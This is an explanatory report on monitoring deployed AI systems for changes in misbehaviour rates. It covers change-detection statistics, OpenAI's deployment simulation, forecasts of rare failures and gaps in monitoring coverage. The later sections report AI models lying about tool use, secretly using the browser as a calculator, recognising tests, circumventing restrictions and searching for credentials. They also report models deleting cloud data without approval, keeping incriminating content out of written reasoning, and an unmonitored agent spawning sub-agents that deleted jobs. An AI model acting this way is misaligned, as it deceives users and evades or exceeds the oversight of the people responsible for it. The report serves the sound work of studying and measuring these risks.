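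After a fix, the analyst can start the sum at *h*/2 instead of zero. If the fix has failed and the average is still one standard deviation too high, the alarm then comes after about six days instead of ten. Starting at *h*/2 causes only slightly more false alarms.

### Tests that stay valid when checked daily

Many statistical tests are designed for a single look at the data. If an analyst repeats such a test every day and stops at the first alarming result, the chance of a false alarm grows with each repetition. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary confidence limit that should be wrong 10% of the time. When they recalculated it after each new observation, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

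One remedy is to divide the 10% among the checks, for example 5% for the first, 2.5% for the second and so on. Later checks then get almost no allowance, so they can raise an alarm only if the evidence is overwhelming. A better remedy is an anytime-valid test, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often someone checks.

Such a test can work like a bet. Suppose 10% of replies on some topic have been inadequate, and reviewers now label new replies picked at random. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1. Each inadequate reply doubles the money, and each adequate one reduces it to 8/9 of what it was. If the true rate is still 10%, the bet is fair:

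0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

In a fair game, the probability of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check the balance after every reply, raise an alarm at $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the rate has risen to 20%, the balance will reach $20 after about 70 replies on average. Statisticians call such a balance an e-process. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), the evidence remains valid no matter when or why someone stops the test.

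Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this idea into an alarm rule. The analyst calculates an upper limit for the system's original risk and chooses a tolerance, such as five percentage points. As new labels arrive, the analyst updates an anytime-valid lower limit for the current risk, and raises an alarm when:

lower limit for current risk > upper limit for original risk + tolerance

If conditions keep changing, the "current risk" in this rule is the average since monitoring began, so the rule can be slow to detect an increase. Suppose 2% of replies are inadequate for 300 days, and then 6% are. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average takes another 100 days to pass the limit, even with perfect data. The analyst can avoid this delay by starting a new test every day and acting on the first alarm, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of ever raising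 a false alarm, the first one will come after at least 100 days on average, but it will probably come eventually.

These tests also need labels, which are expensive. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use prediction-powered inference to combine a few true labels with many from a grader, which reduces the number of true labels needed. In one experiment, they gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 onwards, with one true label and 15 grader labels at each step. The average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using only the true labels.

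The grader therefore helped, but the method still needed about 220 true labels after the risk passed the limit. That is about two days' work for a provider that labels 100 conversations a day, and about three weeks' work for one that labels ten. The default settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have taken longer.

### The cost of watching many metrics

A provider that tracks 20 problems in each of ten countries has 200 metrics. If each metric has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, staff will receive an average of two false alarms a day. If the metrics are independent, there will be at least one false alarm on 87% of days. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will probably start to ignore alarms altogether.

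Raising alarm thresholds reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. To get only one false alarm every 100 days across all 200 metrics, the provider would have to cut each metric's daily chance of a false alarm to 0.005% by raising the threshold from 2.3 to 3.9 standard deviations above normal. If one metric then suddenly rises by three standard deviations, the chance of an alarm on the first day falls from 75% to 19%.

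The provider could instead keep the lower threshold and require two high days in a row. If days are independent, this rule gives a false alarm about every 50 days and has a 56% chance of detecting the same rise by the second day. But for a problem that can kill someone overnight, a provider should probably act on the first high count. It can review minor problems weekly without an automatic alarm.

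Participants in the NIST workshops wanted agreed-upon "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review. Rao and colleagues list setting baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice, so each provider has to justify its own.

### Detecting a change in use

Analysts can also compare what people send to the system in two periods. The comparison needs no labels, so it can give an early sign that conditions have changed.

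For a quantity such as the length of a conversation, a common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = largest value of |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of conversations with length *x* or less. If 60% of last month's conversations had at most ten messages, but only 52% of this month's did, *D* is at least 0.08. With *n* conversations from each month, *D* is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/*n*). This threshold falls from about 0.06 with 1,000 conversations a month to about 0.002 with a million. A large provider will therefore find statistically significant differences almost every time it compares two months, and most will be too small to matter.

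The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit-scoring models, measures the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. The analyst divides the inputs into categories and compares each category's old share *a* with its new share *b*:

PSI = sum over all categories of (*b* − *a*) × ln(*b*/*a*)

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change. Suppose personal chats rise from 10% to 20% of use, and coding chats fall from 90% to 80%. The PSI is 0.08, so a dashboard that follows the convention would show the traffic as stable. Yet this shift can have a large effect on risk:

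| | Share before | Share after | Problems per 10,000 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding chats | 90% | 80% | 1 |
| Personal chats | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| Overall rate before | | | 2.9 |
| Overall rate after | | | 4.8 |

The overall rate rises by two thirds, although the model behaves exactly as before in both kinds of chat.

Conversely, a large change in inputs can be harmless. A flood of maths homework at exam time might raise the PSI without adding any dangerous conversations. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted pictures of handwritten digits in several ways. Shifting the digits looked like the mildest distortion to a person, but only that one consistently raised a simple neural network's error rate beyond their tolerance. They conclude that alarms should depend on whether a change makes the system perform worse. This is sensible if labels are available, and comparing inputs still helps in deciding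 what to label first.

### Separating users from behaviour

To find out whether the model has changed, an analyst can calculate what the new rate would have been with the old mix of users. Epidemiologists do the same when they adjust death rates for age. The total change in the rate then has two parts:

effect of the mix = sum of (new share − old share) × old rate

effect of behaviour = sum of new share × (new rate − old rate)

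In the example, the effect of the mix is 1.9 per 10,000 and the effect of behaviour is zero.

A change of users can also hide a worse model. Suppose the rate in personal chats rises from 20 to 30 per 10,000, while personal chats fall from 10% to 6% of use. The overall rate drops from 2.9 to 2.7. With the old mix, it would have risen to 3.9.

Overseers need the adjusted rate to help decide whether to withdraw a new model, and the unadjusted rate to see how many people encounter the problem. In the first example, 66% more chats go wrong even though the model is unchanged. The provider may need stronger safeguards for personal chats now that there are more of them.

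The adjustment can miss changes within a category. For example, "personal chats" could shift from recipes to bereavement, and the analyst would mistake the resulting rise for a change in the model. The model may also have caused the change in use, since a warmer model may attract lonelier users.

*WATCH* (2025) describes an anytime-valid method that helps distinguish a change in inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outputs. When a provider is introducing a new model, it can more simply assign some users to the new model at random and keep others on the old one during the same weeks. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups must then come from the model. This doesn't work for a change that reaches everyone at once.

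### When the grader changes

A new grader can cause a jump in the measured rate even if the true rate hasn't changed. For example, if the old grader flagged 4.0 conversations per 10,000 in June and a new one with better recall flags 6.0 in July, the problem will appear to have grown by half.

The provider can make the series comparable again by running the new grader on conversations from June. If the new grader flags 5.9 per 10,000 in a sample of a million, nearly all the apparent rise came from the change of grader, and the remaining difference is well within what chance could produce. Similarly, Williams and colleagues note that after changing its graders, OpenAI recalculated GPT-5's scores on a set of difficult test prompts so that they could be compared with later models' scores.

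Rescoring is possible only if the provider still has the old text. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days has only that long to rescore them, unless it sets aside a sample in advance. If the text is gone, the provider can run both graders on the same new traffic for a few weeks and use the ratio between their results to adjust the old figures. This assumes the ratio was the same in the past, which may be wrong if the old cases were easier or harder to recognise.

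A change in the written policy or in the instructions to human reviewers can cause the same kind of jump, so the provider should mark all such changes on the chart. Rescoring makes the figures comparable, but it doesn't show which grader is right.

### When staff act on a warning

When staff act on a correct warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm in the records. This problem affects AI monitoring as well as hospital software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Suppose the software flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of these cases, so only ten patients deteriorate. The software's precision then appears to be 10% instead of 40%, and it would appear even lower if staff had prevented more cases.

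If the hospital then retrains the software on these records, the new version will rate similar patients as low risk. Staff may stop treating them, and more will deteriorate.

The same thing can happen when an AI provider bans an account that seems to be preparing a fraud. If the ban works, no victim will complain, and nothing will confirm that the flag was right. Faster responses by staff can also change the apparent precision, even if the users and the grader stay the same. A participant in the NIST workshops asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and interventions affects drift monitoring, and Rao and colleagues offer no answer.

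The simplest solution is to judge a flag by what the conversation contained at the time, not by what happened later. This works for a grader that detects dangerous requests, but not for one that predicts whether someone will come to harm. For such predictions, the provider can record every intervention and study the flagged cases in which nobody intervened, but these will usually be milder because staff act on the most worrying cases first. The provider could avoid this bias by not acting on a random sample of flags, which may be acceptable for spam but not when users may be suicidal.

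### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

A system can change even when its provider hasn't released a new model. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described infrastructure faults that had made Claude's responses worse for some users. The postmortem is about answer quality, but a provider could miss a change in safety for the same reasons.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

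Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, a bug in software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips, sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

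A fault like this can have only a small effect on an overall score. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. To distinguish that drop from chance, Anthropic would have to ask about 500,000 questions before the fault and 500,000 after it. Even if 16% of requests went there, it would need about 1,250 before and 1,250 after. But if it calculated a separate score for each type of server, it could detect the drop from 80% to 60% with a few hundred questions.

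Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. That would help with faults of this kind, but in April 2026 it had to explain another decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints to three product changes made between 4 March and 16 April:

- a lower default setting for how much Claude reasons before answering
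- a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions
- an instruction to keep answers short

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop.

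In both cases, user reports helped the company find the causes. A sudden rise in complaints can therefore reveal a change that automatic metrics miss.

### How much rates vary under one model

Rates of misbehaviour can change while the same model is deployed, which makes it hard to attribute a new rate to a new model. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT under GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, but for the categories with the most variation, the differences between models were larger.

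This doesn't show that the model itself matters little, because OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation) and made other adjustments during the deployments. The researchers acknowledge that these changes confound the comparison, and note that use can also shift with the seasons, world events and new applications.

Some of the weekly variation was probably chance. The GPT-5 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 15,000 a week if evenly spread. A problem that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear once or twice in such a week, so its measured rate could easily double or fall to zero.

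Some differences between models are too large to be due to chance. The rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5 to 38.0 under GPT-5.1, or from about 23 cases to 76 in the samples. A change in users or in the system prompt could still explain part of that rise. A provider that compares only the week before a release with the week after may blame the new model for an ordinary fluctuation, or miss a real change because a fluctuation cancels it out.

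## Predicting misbehaviour rates before a release from recorded traffic

Comparing the weeks before and after a release can show that a new model behaves worse, but only after people have used it. In June 2026, OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method for estimating a new model's failure rates before release. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations with the current model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how many of the new replies are bad.

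### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample. Software picks user messages at random from recent production traffic. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. Regenerate. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Audit. Automated reviewers search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed.
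4. Estimate. Staff add any new failures to the list and fix the instructions of a grader for each one. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. Check. After the release, the same graders label real traffic from the new model, and staff compare the results with the forecasts.

The new model writes only the last reply in each recorded conversation, so the simulation can't show how a conversation develops when that model writes every reply. If a user asked three questions about a tax form, for example, the new model receives the first two questions, its predecessor's answers to them and the third question, and writes only the third answer. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates, but it might for problems that build up slowly. Emotional reliance may be one such problem. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000 replies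 and the real rate was 32.1, though other errors could also explain the gap.

Using the same graders before and after the release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all cases, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will look accurate. The "real" rates below are those the graders found in production traffic.

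### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, held with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about tools. They left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, so the results may not apply to that traffic.

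The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts before the release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, after the release. They first looked at the real rates a day later, so the new forecasts were blind but came too late to inform the decision to release.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had failed. The other was a "no change" forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rates as the old one.

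| Test | Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | Difficult prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Right direction, all changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | Difficult prompts: 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's real rate, changes of at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | No change: 3 of 11 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's real rate, smaller changes | 3 of 9 | No change: 6 of 9 |

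The simulation's best result is in the first row, but it rests on only 13 cases. The difficult prompts missed six of these. Three of the misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the prompts could not indicate a direction, which is a real weakness of this method. Without the extremism cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

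Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are a hundred times more common than others and mostly stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that rates would not change. The median error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports it as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7.

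The main registered test asked whether the simulation beat "no change" across all 20 categories. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* by how surprising it made the real result, with *K* cases in *N* replies:

score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better. The simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of "no change" (p = 0.66). In other words, if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two thirds of the time. The test gives most weight to common categories, so a few large errors and successes largely determined the result:

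| GPT-5.4, cases per 100,000 replies | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

When most rates barely move, a forecast of no change is hard to beat, but it cannot identify an increase before release. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But a provider relying on it would also have expected fabricated facts to fall by half, and they increased.

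### The calculator-hacking error

The simulation's worst error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while appearing to search. This behaviour was first seen in GPT-5.1. The answer may be right, but the user is misled about where it came from. When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release.

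For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders found 35.2 in real traffic, about 21 times as many. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation had predicted a drop of about 85%, but the rate more than tripled. In a sample of 700,000 replies, staff would have found about 250 cases instead of the predicted 12.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own production conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in the rates, beyond chance, had to come from the simulated environment. Comparing these results with GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations showed the effect of a change in what users were asking. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of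 about 2.5 instead of 21.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this. The explanation is plausible for calculator hacking, which can occur only if the model opens its browser. A small difference in how the software presents that tool could make the model use it less often.

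A provider can run a similar check before a release by simulating the current model, whose real rates it already knows. If the simulated rate of calculator hacking is far from the current model's real rate, staff should not trust the simulation's forecast for the next model. The check can't detect errors caused by a change in users. Sampling the most recent conversations may reduce these errors, because rates also drift while one model is in use.

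The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic. The researchers had calculated in advance that they could rule out new problems that occur in about 0.003% of replies or more. A problem that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and almost certainly at least ten times. But the calculation assumes that the audit catches every problem that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, though the problem was relatively common there.

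### Whether models can recognise the simulation

Because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 could tell the simulation from real use. They showed it complete records and asked it to label each as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real traffic as a test, compared with 5.1% of simulated traffic and 99–100% of conventional tests. The conventional tests were easy to recognise because of features such as exam-style questions. Most of the real traffic it mislabelled came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

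A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily reason about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 identified every record from SWE-bench, a programming test, as a test, but its written reasoning during the tasks never mentioned being tested for alignment. Such mentions appeared 27% of the time in tests for scheming, 0.018% in real traffic and 0.007% in the simulation.

These results are good evidence that real conversations make a more natural test than invented ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and might detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own.

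### Simulating the tools that agents use

Agents are harder to simulate because a run can include hundreds of tool calls, and the results of those calls depend on files and services that may have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the provider is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses.

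Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 runs of coding agents used by OpenAI's employees. They showed a judge, based on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated endings of a run and asked which was real. Without help, the simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from pure guessing, when the tool simulator had four aids:

- the record of the original run
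- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of past tool responses
- read-only access to network services

The result is encouraging, but the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other. The simulator may therefore have adapted to this judge's criteria, and the model under test could detect flaws that those criteria don't cover.

### A version that outsiders can run

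Outside researchers, who can't obtain a provider's private conversations, can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models.

The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in production traffic. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In a similar comparison on three models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would have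 the higher rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Forecasts this rough can separate common problems from rare ones, but they can't show whether a problem has doubled. Errors for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat has few conversations that resemble an agent's work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

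Most outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. Outsiders would also have to build graders and might reach the model through different safeguards, so their errors could be larger than those Sheahan and Carroll found.

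They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of these models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They found almost no change when they repeated the ranking with o3, but that is also an OpenAI model. The agreement with a competitor's tool is better evidence against such bias, though both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults rather than rare, dangerous ones.

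### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

A simulation can find only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a sample of 1 million contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%

If a failure occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations, a provider would have to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a week would have about ten such failures every week. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to estimate the rates of such rare problems. This can't help with failures that arise only from a new ability, because users of the old model had no reason to ask for it.

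In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't yet occurred in any test. A model can give different replies to the same query. If it refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, they say the query has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. An ordinary test samples only one reply per query, so it would almost certainly miss the harmful one.

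A larger set of queries will usually contain some with higher elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. The method assumes that, for large *n*, this rises according to a fixed rule:

ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) = *c* − *k* ln *n*

The constants *c* and *k* define a straight line. The researchers fit it to the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, then extend it to larger values of *n*. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. In the invented example below, testers have measured the first two rows and calculated the others:

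| One query in | Elicitation probability | −ln *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.1 |

Each time *n* grows tenfold, −ln *Q* falls by a third. At that rate, the worst of 100,000 queries would produce misbehaviour about once in 60 attempts, even though no query in the test of 1,000 looks dangerous.

Many small probabilities can also add up. If the elicitation probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one failure is:

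1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, this is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers calculated how likely several Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer to each request. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

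Across all test sizes, forecasts from the new method, which uses only the highest results, were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the results, was off by a factor of about 250. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low could lead a provider to release a dangerous model.

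In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full replies and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Predictions of its highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases where a provider most needs a forecast, when no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one.

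The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which queries were in the test set. The published forecasts have no uncertainty ranges and extrapolate by a factor of at most 1,000. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of queries, but nobody has checked this against real outcomes.

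Grading errors are another obstacle. Jones and colleagues could mostly avoid graders by calculating the probability of one fixed answer, but a provider would want to count harmful answers in any wording, which requires a grader. When harmful answers are rare, the grader's false alarms could easily outnumber them, and the extrapolated line would reflect the grader's mistakes more than the model's behaviour.

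### How OpenAI has used simulation since

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the company's simulation "still experimental" and warns of sometimes significant biases. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI used the method to forecast changes in forbidden content.

For that card, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, and compared the two simulations so that errors affecting both models equally would cancel out. OpenAI predicted a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40% in bad responses on mental health. No other change was statistically significant. The test allowed a 10% chance of a false positive in each category, without correcting for the number of categories, so one of the two changes could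 well be noise. OpenAI also compared its simulation of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5's real traffic and found a median error of a factor of 1.2.

But OpenAI didn't complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5 because, it said, it had changed the simulation too much since April to check the earlier forecasts fairly. In April, the company forecast that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference from GPT-5.5. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in measurement. To avoid this problem, a provider could keep a copy of the old simulation and graders until it has checked the forecasts.

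OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.6 Sol on its employees' coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model misbehaved more than GPT-5.5, for example by circumventing restrictions. The highest rate was about 0.25% of tasks. OpenAI judged the absolute rates to be low and released the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports simulations of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and Sol received 73. This is a 53% drop, but with so few flags the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

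Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra had fewer flags only because it behaved better when it recognised a test, but a model can also recognise a test without writing that down.

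The grader relied on that written reasoning to identify misbehaviour. OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the grader missed.

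## What the records leave out

A grader can miss misbehaviour in an agent run it checks, but many runs and conversations never reach a grader. Coverage is the share of all use that monitoring examines. Some unmonitored use is still in the provider's storage, where an analyst can search it later. The provider has deleted the rest or never recorded it, so nobody can examine it after something goes wrong.

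### Traffic excluded for privacy or contractual reasons

Providers promise some customers not to read or keep their conversations. The misbehaviour rates from Williams and colleagues omit temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments. They also cover only ChatGPT, so they exclude coding tools and requests through the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

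These exclusions are reasonable, but the excluded use may be unusual. Someone may open a temporary chat to ask about something embarrassing or illegal. An attached file might be a medical report that the model misreads. A company that builds a companion app through the API can give the model standing instructions that make it behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

Suppose a provider measures 60% of its traffic and finds a problem in 10 of every 100,000 replies. The overall rate would be 6 per 100,000 if the problem never occurred in the other 40%, and 26 per 100,000 if it were five times as common there. The provider can correctly report a rate of 10 per 100,000 as long as it says which traffic it measured.

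### Models that people run themselves

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer then has no conversation logs to analyse. It may be able to count downloads, but one copy can serve thousands of people while another sits unused. If another company hosts the model as a service, that company has logs, but the developer usually can't see them.

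An overseer can't assume that a misuse rate measured on ChatGPT also applies to a downloadable model of similar ability. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and people banned by a provider have a reason to switch to one. If a fraudster banned from Claude carries on with a downloaded model, Anthropic will record less misuse even though the total hasn't fallen.

A model's abilities may also spread through distillation, even if nobody can download the model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a model trained on them improves on tests of high-risk skills. Anthropic can check its own records for signs that someone is collecting transcripts, but it can't monitor what people do with the resulting model.

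### Contractor chats without biological-weapons classifiers

A provider's monitoring can also be off without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August disclosed a gap of this kind that had lasted about eleven months.

Anthropic uses contractors, hired through outside vendors, to talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. It also has classifiers that block replies that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the record of flags, so an analyst counting flags would have found none, however many dangerous requests the contractors had made.

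Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) came out during the gap. It listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic has since corrected that rating to low. An overseer can't tell from a list of protections how much traffic each one checks, so a provider should publish both the list and those figures.

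The chats still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent on these platforms, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

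This is good evidence against widespread misuse, but it can't rule out a few serious cases. Finding nothing in 30 of 378 transcripts is consistent with up to about 35 bad ones among the 378, and the review can't count anything that Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it considers other unknown gaps more likely now that it has found this one.

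### The agent that deleted other people's jobs

The August report also describes a case with no record to search, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* and ai.rud.is both summarise. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which Anthropic wasn't monitoring either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because of the damage.

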